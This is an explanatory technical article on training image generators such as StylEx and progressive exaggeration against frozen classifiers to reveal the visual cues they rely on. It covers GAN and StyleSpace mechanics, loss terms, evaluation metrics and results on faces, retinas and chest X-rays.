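# Training image generators on a classifier's output to reveal the cues it relies on

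## Why train a generator on the classifier it is meant to explain?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and gives a probability for each of several labels. It learns from labelled examples without being told which visual properties to use, and what it learns is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Researchers who want to know why it gives one label and not another can instead train a second network, an image generator, to redraw a picture with one property altered at a time. They keep the classifier's weights fixed, and its output on each redrawn picture shows whether the property mattered.

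*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues at Google, 2021) introduced a system called StylEx and used it to examine a classifier that separates cats from dogs. The classifier's output changed with the shape of the eyes, whether the ears were pointed or dropped, and whether the mouth was open. Each of these is a cue, meaning a visual property that alters the classifier's output when it changes. Slit pupils are a fair reason to call an animal a cat, but an open mouth is a poor reason to call it a dog, because cats open their mouths too. A classifier can still use an open mouth to improve its accuracy, because dogs have their mouths open more often in photographs.

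The open mouth comes close to being a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many cases. Some classifiers fail on cows on a beach because the training photographs showed cows on grass. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases.

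Ordinary testing does not reveal which cues a classifier relies on. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all pass the same-layout test, so the score cannot show which rule the network follows.

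The classifier's output comes in two forms, and the difference matters for measuring a cue. Inside the network, each class gets a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. For a two-way decision the sigmoid function turns the logit *l* into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l}}$$

Increasing the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, while an equal increase from 4 to 6 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. So when the classifier is already sure about an image, a cue that changes the logit may barely change the probability.

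### What a heatmap leaves open

The most common visual explanation is the heatmap, which colours each region of an image by its influence on the classifier's output. Some heatmap methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the activations in the classifier's deep layers.

A heatmap for a cat photograph might highlight the eyes. That is useful, but it would highlight the same place whether the classifier responded to the shape of the pupil, the colour of the iris or the size of the whole eye. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) gives this as the reason to look beyond heatmaps, which show a region but not which of its attributes matters. A heatmap also doesn't show how the eyes would have to change for the classifier to switch to "dog". And some properties, such as overall colour or proportion, have no single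 location to highlight.

Heatmaps can work very well when a shortcut occupies a particular part of the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test that put a white five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of every automobile picture in the training set. On marked images, a pixel-gradient map peaked on the square 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM peaked there every time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) states that summaries of many heatmaps can reveal watermarks in horse photographs even when few images carry them and their position varies.

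In the white-square test, though, the tester knew which corner to watch. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods help when the tester does not know the cue. They trained classifiers on images with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background planted as a signal for one class. They counted a classifier as dependent on the signal only if adding it to other images made the classifier predict that class more than 85% of the time. When the test images contained the signal, heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes but did less well on the blur. When the images did not contain it, as would be the case for someone who does not know what to look for, none of the methods could reliably tell a dependent classifier from a sound one. Heatmaps also gave false alarms,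 highlighting the signal for classifiers that did not rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked whether they would recommend the classifier for use. No method helped participants spot the problem unless they had been warned about possible spurious signals. Even then, the only method that helped was one that tests a concept the user supplies, and it helped only with visible signals. So the evidence for heatmaps is much stronger for checking a cue somebody already suspects than for finding one nobody has named.

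Some cues are spread across the whole image and are barely visible. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images that had learned to pick up traces of file processing, because all the real photographs had come through one service and all the synthetic ones through another. The paper treats a map shown to a human moderator as a causal claim that should come with a causal test. The simplest such test is to change the suspected cue and run the classifier again.

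### Changing the picture instead

A counterfactual image is an edited version of an image that shows what would change the classifier's output. For example, it might show that if the pupils had been larger, the probability of "cat" would have been ten points lower. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) divides the methods for making these images into simple edits, such as a shift in hue or contrast, and synthesis by a generative model. Simple edits are easy to make, but somebody has to choose them, which requires already having an idea of what the cue might be. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly criticises methods that perturb an image and observe the output, because they start from changes to the image, whereas the user would like to choose a change in the decision and learn what input produces it.

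An investigator wants a counterfactual image that is realistic and differs from the original in one recognisable way. If the counterfactual to a cat photograph is an arbitrary photograph of a dog, everything has changed and the comparison isolates nothing. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err, have the opposite problem, because the changes are small but people usually cannot interpret them. Even a smooth morph from cat to dog alters the ears, eyes and muzzle together. Changing one feature at a time calls for a generator with separate controls.

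The methods in question mostly build on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two networks in competition. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z*, the latent code, into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator *D* receives real and generated images mixed together and gives each a probability of being real. Both train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

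$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* stands for a real image and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each improving in response to the other. They prove that with unlimited capacity the contest ends when generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than chance. In practice, the generator may collapse, mapping many different latent codes to the same few images.

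A GAN by itself only turns latent codes into images. To explain a decision about an existing photograph, one first needs a latent code for that photograph. An encoder network produces this code, and the generator can then rebuild the image from it. If the rebuilt cat differs slightly from the cat in the photograph, the explanation applies to the rebuilt image rather than the original.

### StyleGAN2 and its style coordinates

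StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, built at the chip company NVIDIA, supplies the separate controls. Its latent code passes through several stages on the way to an image:

1. A mapping network turns the random code *z* into an intermediate code *w* of 512 numbers.
2. For each layer of the generator, an affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant) turns *w* into a list of style values.
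3. Each layer works on a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image some pattern occurs. One style value belongs to each incoming feature map, and the layer multiplies every weight that reads from that map by it.
4. The layer rescales the result, so that a large style value does not swamp the layers after it.

A style value thus controls the strength of one feature map. The space of all these values is called StyleSpace, and a single value in it is a style coordinate. A generator for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style coordinates, of which 6,048 control feature maps and 3,040 control the conversion into colours. All of them are computed from the same 512 numbers in *w*, so changing *w* changes many at once. But a user can overwrite one style coordinate after the affine maps have computed it and leave the other 9,087 unchanged.

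*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) tested whether that produces one recognisable change. It found StyleSpace significantly more disentangled than the spaces of *z* and *w*, meaning that its coordinates come closer to controlling one property each. In a generator of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map coordinates (31%) acted mainly within one region, such as the hair or the mouth. The share was 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms.

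They also searched for coordinates that match named attributes. Of 26 facial attributes, 16 had at least one coordinate of their own, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair. "Young" was among the ten that had none. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had a separate coordinate, and making a face younger meant moving several of them. A single coordinate therefore often corresponds to a single property, but this isn't guaranteed. The search also relied on attribute labels, which aren't available for a cue that has no name.

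### Three ways to measure a difference

Checking a generator of this kind takes three different comparisons. The first concerns the classifier's output before and after a picture has gone through the generator. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class probabilities *P* and *Q*:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions *P* and *Q* is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. If *P* is 90% cat and 10% dog while *Q* is evenly split, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives 0.51, so the order matters.

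For the realism of a whole collection of generated images, researchers use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They feed real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on everyday photographs, and record the activations in a late layer. They then compare the mean *m* and covariance *C* of those activations with the values $m_r$ and $C_r$ for real images:

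$$FID = \lVert m - m_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_r - 2(C C_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and adding noise or blur to the images steadily raises it. However, Karras and colleagues show generators with identical FID and plainly different quality. They suspect this happens because Inception-type networks respond more to texture than to shape.

The third measure compares one image with another. Subtracting them pixel by pixel works badly, since a blurred photograph stays numerically close to the original but looks quite different. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both images through a trained network, takes the squared differences between their activations, weights each channel, averages over positions and adds up the layers. The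 weights are learned from people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Without this tuning, distances from three standard networks scored 67% to 69% on agreement with these judgments, compared with 63% for pixel distance and only 74% for people.

### What the generator leaves out

FID, LPIPS and the discriminator all rely on networks other than the classifier under study. A generator can therefore do well on every usual criterion without reproducing any of the cues the classifier uses. This could not happen in Goodfellow and colleagues' ideal limit, because a perfect copy of the data would include every detail. But real generators have limited capacity, and the discriminator most heavily penalises the flaws that make a fake easiest to detect.

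A generator trained without regard to the classifier may leave out the details the classifier relies on, and medical images show this most clearly. A classifier for diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina, may depend on hard exudates, which are small bright deposits. A generated retina without them still looks like a retina, and it differs from the original in so few places that a distance averaged over the whole image hardly changes. Lang and Mosseri warn that a GAN trained on retinal images without regard to the classifier may fail to draw such details. In the StylEx experiments, a generator trained this way produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no setting of its controls could have revealed the cue. Generated faces can also lack details. Wu and colleagues dropped nine attributes from their search, including baldness, moustaches and necklaces, because the generated faces did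 not represent them well.

The opposite problem is a surplus of controls for features the classifier ignores. Of the localised coordinates that Wu and colleagues found in the face generator, 35% acted on clothes and 21% on hair. Only 1.4%, about 26 of 1,871, acted on the eyes. These shares reflect how the training images vary. If a classifier relies on the eyes, most of these controls would be irrelevant, and the one that matters might be missing or might also change other features.

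Classifier-specific training, the proposed remedy, includes the frozen classifier in the generator's training. The classifier's output can be fed to the generator as an input, or a penalty can be added when a redrawn image gets a different output from the original. StylEx does both. A retinal image redrawn without its exudates may still pass the discriminator, but if the classifier relies on exudates, its output changes and the penalty increases the generator's loss.

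## How does progressive exaggeration tie a generator to the classifier's probability?

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) introduced progressive exaggeration two years before StylEx. Like StylEx, the method uses the classifier both as an input to the generator and as a term in its loss. A user supplies a photograph and asks for a version that the classifier would score higher or lower by a chosen amount. Increasing that amount step by step produces a series of pictures that runs from one side of the classifier's decision boundary to the other.

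The method needs nothing from the classifier except its output and the gradient of that output with respect to the pixels, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

### The encoder, the bins and the generator

An encoder *E* compresses a photograph *x* into a latent code *E*(*x*). The classifier gives the photograph a probability *f*(*x*), and the user asks for a change δ, so the target is *f*(*x*) + δ. The generator does not receive this target as a decimal. Singla and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, and the generator receives the number *k* of the bin that contains the target:

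$$x_\delta = G(E(x),\, k)$$

The bin number enters every block of the generator through conditional batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the feature maps by amounts learned for each bin. The latent code holds details specific to the photograph, such as whose face it is, and the bin number sets how strongly the generated image should show the class.

### A discriminator that knows the order of the bins

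An ordinary discriminator is trained only to distinguish real images from generated ones. In progressive exaggeration, it also receives a bin number with each image. Real photographs are paired with the bin that matches the classifier's output on them, and generated images are paired with the generator's target bin. Even a realistic image of a frowning person should therefore score badly if the target was the top bin for "smiling".

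The discriminator's score is the sum of a part for realism and a part for the match between image and bin. To compute the match, it extracts a list of features φ(*x*) from the image and multiplies them by learned vectors *v*:

$$r(k \mid x) = \sum_{i<k} v_i^{T}\phi(x)$$

The standard projection discriminator has a separate vector for each bin, and nothing in its formula relates bin 8 to bin 9. Singla and colleagues adapted it to sum vectors, so neighbouring bins share all but one. Bin 8 uses the first seven vectors, and bin 9 uses those seven plus an eighth. Each vector in effect tests whether the image belongs above a certain bin. What the discriminator learns from slightly smiling faces therefore carries over to broadly smiling ones.

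### What the other losses prevent

The discriminator is a separate network from the classifier, and the two can disagree. A generated face might look to the discriminator like a typical member of bin 9 while the classifier gives it only 0.5. To prevent this, a KL loss runs each generated picture through the frozen classifier and compares the result with the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = D_{KL}\big(f(x)+\delta \;\|\; f(x_\delta)\big)$$

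If the target is 0.8, the loss is 0.09 when the classifier returns 0.6 and 0.83 when it returns 0.2. Used alone, this loss could lead the generator to produce adversarial examples. The discriminator makes those less likely, since the picture must also pass as real.

Two further losses keep the picture recognisable. Writing $k_0$ for the bin of the original photograph, they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x - G(E(x),\, k_0)\rVert_1 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \lVert x - G(E(x_\delta),\, k_0)\rVert_1$$

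The bars denote the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The reconstruction loss penalizes the generator for altering a photograph when the user has asked for no change. The cycle loss encodes a picture already moved to another bin, moves it back to the original bin, and compares the result with the original photograph. If the generator had swapped in a different person during the first move, it could not recover the original. Singla and colleagues weighted both terms at 100 in the total loss, and the adversarial and classifier terms at 1.

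### One face, from 0.2 to 0.8

A step of 0.1 divides the probability range into ten bins. If the classifier gives a face a 0.2 probability of "smiling", that face falls at the start of bin 3.

1. The encoder computes the latent code of the face once.
2. The generator combines that code with bins 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in turn, which produces six pictures with targets of 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.8. Each picture comes from the original code, so errors do not build up from one to the next.
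3. The discriminator checks the last picture against bin 9, using the sum of eight vectors. For the original face it would use two.
4. The classifier scores the last picture. If it returns 0.7 instead of 0.8, the KL loss is 0.026, and its gradient passes back through the classifier to adjust the generator.
5. The encoder turns the last picture into a new code, and the generator redraws it for bin 3. Any difference from the original face adds to the cycle loss.

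The last three steps happen only in training. After that, generating pictures from a new photograph takes one pass through the encoder and one pass through the generator for each picture.

Requests in the same bin produce the same picture. The top bin covers every logit above 2.2, so requesting a probability of 0.91 has the same result as requesting 0.999.

### Tests on faces and X-rays

Singla and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs with forty labelled attributes, and on CheXpert, a set of 224,000 chest X-rays. They explained classifiers for "smiling", "young" and cardiomegaly (an abnormally enlarged heart), using images of 128 by 128 pixels.

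Their baseline was xGEM, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, had introduced a year earlier. In xGEM the generator and encoder train without the classifier. To explain a decision, xGEM starts from the photograph's latent code and searches nearby codes *z* for one whose image stays close to the original but gets a different label *y′*:

$$\tilde{x} = G\Big(\arg\min_z \; L(x, G(z)) + \lambda\, \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big)\Big)$$

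Here *L* measures the difference between the images, ℓ is the classifier's loss for the new label, and λ sets their relative weight. *LeapFactual* (2025) makes the same distinction between counterfactual methods that use generators, separating those that optimise each image individually from those that train the generator conditioned on the classifier's output.

Progressive exaggeration produced much more realistic pictures than xGEM. Its FID was 35.8 versus 106.3 for smiling, 53.4 versus 117.9 for age, and 58.1 versus 326.3 for cardiomegaly. A face-recognition network matched the edited face to the original person in 85.3% of cases for smiling and 72.2% for age. It matched none of xGEM's faces because they were too blurred.

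Much of this gap probably comes from the kind of generator. The xGEM baseline used a variational autoencoder, a type of network known for blurry output, while progressive exaggeration used a GAN. Singla and colleagues also retrained their age model with one group of losses removed at a time, which separates the contributions better:

| Training | FID | Edited face judged the same person |
|---|---|---|
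| All losses | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| No adversarial loss | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| No classifier loss | 44.9 | 99.4% |
| No reconstruction or cycle loss | 72.2 | 0.0% |

Removing the classifier loss improved both realism, measured by FID, and identity, measured by face verification. This makes sense, because a generator that doesn't have to change the classifier's output can leave the face nearly unchanged. So these measures can't show that the classifier loss helps. The exact figures also depend heavily on the weight of the loss. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lifted face verification to 96.8%, but raising it to 100 cut face verification to 42.2%.

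The classifier loss is meant to make the classifier's output match the requested probability. Singla and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found an almost perfect match for age and a looser one for smiling and cardiomegaly.

The average heart size in the generated X-rays rose with the requested cardiomegaly score, although the training included no measure of heart size. Healthy-looking X-rays made from diseased ones had hearts about the same size as those in real healthy X-rays. The match was worse for diseased-looking X-rays made from healthy ones, whose hearts differed in size from those in real diseased X-rays (p < 0.01). The generator also lost fine detail such as the shape of the collar bones. Only 27.9% of edited X-rays were closer to their own original than to other edited X-rays in the encoder's latent space, compared with 88.0% of the faces edited for smiling.

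Singla and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the images, taking the majority of eight votes on each question. In an ordering task, workers saw two versions of a face and chose the one that was younger or smiling more. When the versions came from opposite ends of the series, they were right 94% of the time for age and 89.5% for smiling. For pairs that could be closer together, accuracy fell to 73% for age and 66% for smiling, compared with 50% for guessing.

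In the naming task, workers picked what was changing from a list of age, smile, hairstyle and beard. The majority answer was right for 99% of the smile series, 87% of the beard series, 72% of the age series and 50% of the series that changed a fringe. Individual workers often disagreed, so a single viewer would do less well. The correct answer was always the label the classifier had been trained to predict, which anyone using the method already knows. The task confirms that people can see the change, but it did not test whether they could spot a cue that wasn't on a list.

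### The chest X-ray sequel

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a classifier trained to report 14 findings from chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection. They trained a separate generator for each of three findings: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid in the lungs). They used images of 256 by 256 pixels and ten bins. With fewer bins, the images in a series would have changed too abruptly from one to the next. Because each training batch had to represent every bin, more bins would have required larger batches than their graphics processors' memory allowed.

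The main change was to the reconstruction loss, which now had to protect small details. A pacemaker that vanishes from an X-ray may lead a doctor to think that removing it changed the diagnosis. The new loss compares an image *x* with its reconstruction *x′* region by region:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\sum S_j(x)\,|x - x'|}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{KL}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\big)$$

$S_j(x)$ marks the pixels of region *j*, such as the heart or the lungs. Dividing by the region's size keeps large regions from outweighing small ones. *O* is a detector that estimates the probability of a foreign object at each suspected location. With this loss, 52% of pacemakers were still detectable after editing, up from 40% with the plain pixel loss. For other hardware, the share rose from 32% to 63%. Many objects still disappeared, so the team checked whether pacemakers mattered to the classifier. They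 erased the pacemaker from 300 X-rays with a positive cardiomegaly prediction and filled in the gap from its surroundings. The prediction changed by only 0.03 on average.

The sequel also measured how often the edit moved the classifier's probability from one extreme to the other, by more than 0.8. It did so in 91% of images for cardiomegaly, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for edema. xGEM did equally well on the first two and reached 66% on edema. CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images, reached 43%, 49% and 57%. Its two collections were X-rays that the classifier had scored above 0.9 and X-rays it had scored below 0.1, but its training had no loss based on the classifier's output.

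In the supplement to the preprint, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) report that removing the KL loss from their method lowered its success rate to between 43% and 45%, close to CycleGAN's, but barely changed realism. This is the clearest evidence that the generator has to train on the classifier's output, because images that merely resemble the other class often fail to change the classifier's decision.

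The supplement also gives average values for the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Doctors treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of cardiomegaly. Turning positive X-rays negative lowered the average ratio from 0.56 to 0.42. Turning negative ones positive raised it by only 0.03, to about 0.50, even though the classifier scored the edited images above 0.8. Real X-rays with such scores averaged 0.56. The classifier's output is therefore related to heart size, but something else in the edited images probably helped raise the score.

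### What the radiologists made of it

Twelve radiology residents each looked at six X-rays with the classifier's decision on cardiomegaly. They first saw the decision alone, then a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a progressive exaggeration video in random order. After each, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the system reached its decision.

The average was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.24 for CycleGAN, 3.31 for the heatmap and 3.72 for progressive exaggeration. Only progressive exaggeration was significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.018). It was not significantly better than the heatmap, so the study does not establish that residents understood more from the video than from the heatmap. The residents did rate its changes as more relevant to cardiomegaly than CycleGAN's (3.46 versus 2.83). CycleGAN's videos scored higher on looking like a real X-ray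 and on looking like the same patient, partly because they sometimes showed almost no change.

Progressive exaggeration ranked first as the most helpful explanation in both the paper's text and its table, but the figures differ. According to the text, it was chosen in 57% of responses, while the table gives a mean of 0.24 for the same question.

Ratings like these measure a feeling of understanding, which can be mistaken. When residents saw no explanation, they linked a high rating in 23 of the 72 responses to the decision being correct or to an assumption that the system reasoned as they did, for example by comparing the heart with the chest. Nobody tested whether the videos helped residents predict how the classifier would classify a new X-ray.

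In 17 written responses, residents noted that the progressive exaggeration video also changed the image's density or contrast, which has nothing to do with cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggested that the classifier might be using this as a shortcut, and called for further analysis. However, the same kind of comment also appeared 17 times for CycleGAN, which had no loss tied to the classifier. The change may therefore reflect how high-scoring and low-scoring X-rays typically differ, whether or not the classifier responds to that difference.

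### The same conditioning on vibration signals

*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditioning to recordings from machine bearings. Its generator takes a real signal and a target fault probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and produces a small correction to the signal. The discriminator also receives the target, and a group of frozen classifiers supplies a cross-entropy loss. For a fixed target, this loss differs from the KL loss only by a constant, so it gives the generator the same gradients. The system has no encoder, bins or cycle loss.

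The generator was compared with a method that adjusts each signal directly, without training a generator, until the classifier's output is close enough to the target. Direct adjustment missed the target by less than 0.01 on average. The generator missed by about 0.05, and that average excludes signals that missed by more than 0.25 (77 of 500 in one setting). Once trained, however, the generator is faster, taking a fraction of a second per signal compared with 9 to 26 seconds for direct adjustment.

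Alavi and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting a signal that scores 0.5. In one of their datasets, fewer than 1% of real signals scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a generated signal in that range may be closer to an adversarial example than to a real borderline case. The middle bins of progressive exaggeration carry a similar risk when the classifier is nearly always confident. The chest X-ray follow-up study reduced this risk by collecting 2,500 to 3,000 real images for every bin.

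Newer image methods still condition on a target but replace the GAN. *CounterFlow* (2026), for example, looks for the image closest to the original that gets the target label and is plausible for that class. It approximates this with flow matching, which trains a network to carry samples gradually from one distribution to another.

### One knob for every cue

Once the encoder has processed a photograph, progressive exaggeration can vary only the bin number, so the pictures form a single path. If a smile classifier relies on the corners of the mouth, visible teeth and narrowed eyes, all three can change at every step, and the rise in probability comes from the combination. Lowering the bin number reverses all three. The KL loss depends only on their total effect, so it doesn't train the generator to separate them.

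The discriminator can push the generator to make changes that the classifier ignores. It learns what real images in each bin look like, including whatever tends to accompany the class. If the faces in bin 9 wore more makeup than those in bin 3, adding makeup would help the generator fool the discriminator, even if makeup had no effect on the classifier. A property that changes along the path might therefore be a cue, or it might only be correlated with one. For example, when Singla and colleagues explained a classifier trained on data in which every smiling face was male, the pictures changed gender along with the smile. The radiologists' comments about density raise the same difficulty. Testing whether density is a shortcut would require changing it without changing the heart, which is not possible with a single control.

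Later researchers added more controls. A variant called EPE-mod gives progressive exaggeration several paths. DISSECT learns several concepts at once, and its code, *TensorFlow Implementation of DISSECT*, builds on the original progressive exaggeration code. StylEx instead starts from the style coordinates of StyleGAN2.

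## How does StylEx build the classifier into StyleGAN's training?

StylEx trains its generator to rebuild a photograph so that the classifier gives the copy the same output as the original, whereas progressive exaggeration trains a generator to change that output by a requested amount. In StylEx, the changes come after training, when an investigator overwrites style coordinates one at a time. A generator that can copy a picture without changing the classifier's output should have learned to draw whatever the classifier responds to. The hope is that StyleGAN2's architecture then gives those details their own style coordinates.

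### One cat photograph, there and back

*Explaining in Style* trains a generator *G*, a discriminator *D* and an encoder *E* together, while the classifier *C* stays frozen. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph *x* a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent code *w* of 512 numbers. It replaces StyleGAN2's mapping network, which would have made *w* from random numbers.
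2. The classifier processes the same photograph, and StylEx appends its output *C*(*x*) to *w*. With two classes, the list grows to 514 numbers.
3. An affine map for each layer turns the 514 numbers into style coordinates.
4. The generator draws a rebuilt photograph *x′* from those coordinates.
5. The discriminator judges whether *x′* looks real, the encoder computes a new code from it, and the classifier scores it. If the copy gets only 0.6 for "cat", the loss goes up.
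6. The gradient of the loss passes back through the frozen classifier and adjusts the generator and the encoder.

Some of these details come from a replication by van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), *[Re] Explaining in Style*, who asked Oran Lang, the first author of the StylEx paper, about choices the paper leaves out. They report that the encoder has the same layout as the discriminator, that *C*(*x*) enters as logits, and that the images measure 256 by 256 pixels. They also rebuilt the architecture in another programming framework, loaded Google's published weights for the age classifier, and recovered the same top attributes, which supports their account of the architecture. The training procedure is less certain because Google could not release the training code. A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, also had to reimplement it.

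The third step has a simple form. Because the map is affine, each style coordinate is a sum of a part from the encoder and a part from the classifier:

$$s_i = a_i \cdot w + b_i \cdot C(x) + c_i$$

Training sets the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ and the constant $c_i$, so nobody chooses in advance which coordinates depend on the classifier's output. A coordinate with large values in $b_i$ changes with that output from one photograph to the next, while a coordinate with $b_i$ near zero hardly depends on it.

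The investigator overwrites a single $s_i$ while the appended output, *C*(*x*), keeps its value for the original photograph. In progressive exaggeration, the investigator instead changes the bin number.

### What each part of the loss is for

The full loss is a sum of four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x' - x\rVert_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert_1 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

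The paper's only experiment on the training removes everything involving the classifier at once. Readers have to infer from the design of the other terms what would go wrong without them.

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual GAN loss, which trains the discriminator to tell generated images from real ones and the generator to make them harder to tell apart. Without it, the encoder and generator would be a plain autoencoder, which compresses an image and restores it. Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images because, when a detail is uncertain, averaging the possibilities keeps the expected error low. When Singla and colleagues removed the adversarial loss from progressive exaggeration, the images became less realistic.

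The path regularisation $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ comes unchanged from StyleGAN2. It penalises the generator when equal steps in *w* change the picture by very unequal amounts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mathbb{E}\big(\lVert J_w^{T} y\rVert_2 - a\big)^2$$

Here $J_w$ contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in *w*, *y* is an image of random noise, and *a* is a running average of the lengths. Without this term, a small step in one direction might transform the picture while a long step in another changed nothing, which would make it harder to train the encoder to find the right code for a photograph.

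The reconstruction loss combines three terms because each misses some errors. The pixel difference keeps colours and positions accurate but penalises blur only weakly. LPIPS penalises blur but allows some drift in exact colours. The third term, which StylEx adapts from an image-translation network called StarGAN v2, compares the code of the copy with the code of the original. If the encoder records the shape of the ears in *w* and the generator does not use it, the encoder will not detect that shape in the copy, and the two codes will differ. The encoder could minimise this term by giving every photograph the same code, but then the generator could not rebuild the photographs and the other two terms would rise sharply.

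The classifier loss $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ preserves small details that training with only the other terms would lose, such as the exudates in a diseased retina. *Explaining in Style* also uses it to stop the generator from collapsing into images of only one class.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects the size of the penalty. For the cat whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss is 0.31, while the reverse order would give 0.23. The gap widens when the original's score is more confident. If a photograph scores 0.99 and its copy 0.5, the loss is 1.61, compared with 0.64 in reverse. StylEx therefore heavily penalizes copies that make a confident classification less certain. Progressive exaggeration uses the milder order, with the target first.

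According to van de Geijn and colleagues, the original StylEx weighted the classifier, adversarial and total reconstruction losses at 1 each, and within the reconstruction loss it weighted the pixel term at 1 and the LPIPS and latent-code terms at 0.1 each. Google later changed this formula. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to X-rays and two kinds of eye photograph. Their formula drops the latent-code term, does not list path regularisation, weights the reconstruction and classifier losses at 0.1 each, and puts the classifier's output for the original image first in the KL divergence. They don't compare the old formula with the new one.

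### The classifier enters twice

The classifier's output is both an input to the generator and a part of its loss, and these do different jobs.

The generator receives the classifier's output, *C*(*x*), as an input. *Explaining in Style* argues that style coordinates computed partly from this output will include more attributes that affect the classifier's decision. But a generator can ignore an input. It could receive logits that indicate disease and still produce an image of a healthy retina.

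The loss prevents that, since the copy has to get the right score. But it doesn't determine how the generator organises the information. The loss would be equally low whether one style coordinate controlled the exudates or two hundred did. Nothing else in the training requires one cue per coordinate either, so StylEx relies on StyleGAN2's existing tendency to separate properties.

The combination also creates a possible loophole. Because the generator receives the desired score as an input, it could leave the exudates out of the copy and instead add a faint pattern that pushes the frozen classifier to that score, much as an adversarial example would. The discriminator and reconstruction losses make this harder, but a pattern too faint to see would add little to either. The coordinates that StylEx ranks highest do make visible changes that people can name, which is evidence that such patterns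 don't fully explain the changes in score, though a visible change could still come with an invisible one.

*Explaining in Style* removes the conditioning on the classifier's output and the classifier loss together in its ablation, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Without them, the top coordinates flipped almost as many decisions on faces, far fewer on leaves and none on retinas. This is good evidence for involving the classifier when the cue is subtle. However, the paper describes the comparison model in one passage as StylEx without conditional training and classifier loss, and in another as a standard StyleGAN2, which has no encoder. If the second description is accurate, part of the difference might come from the encoder and its reconstruction losses.

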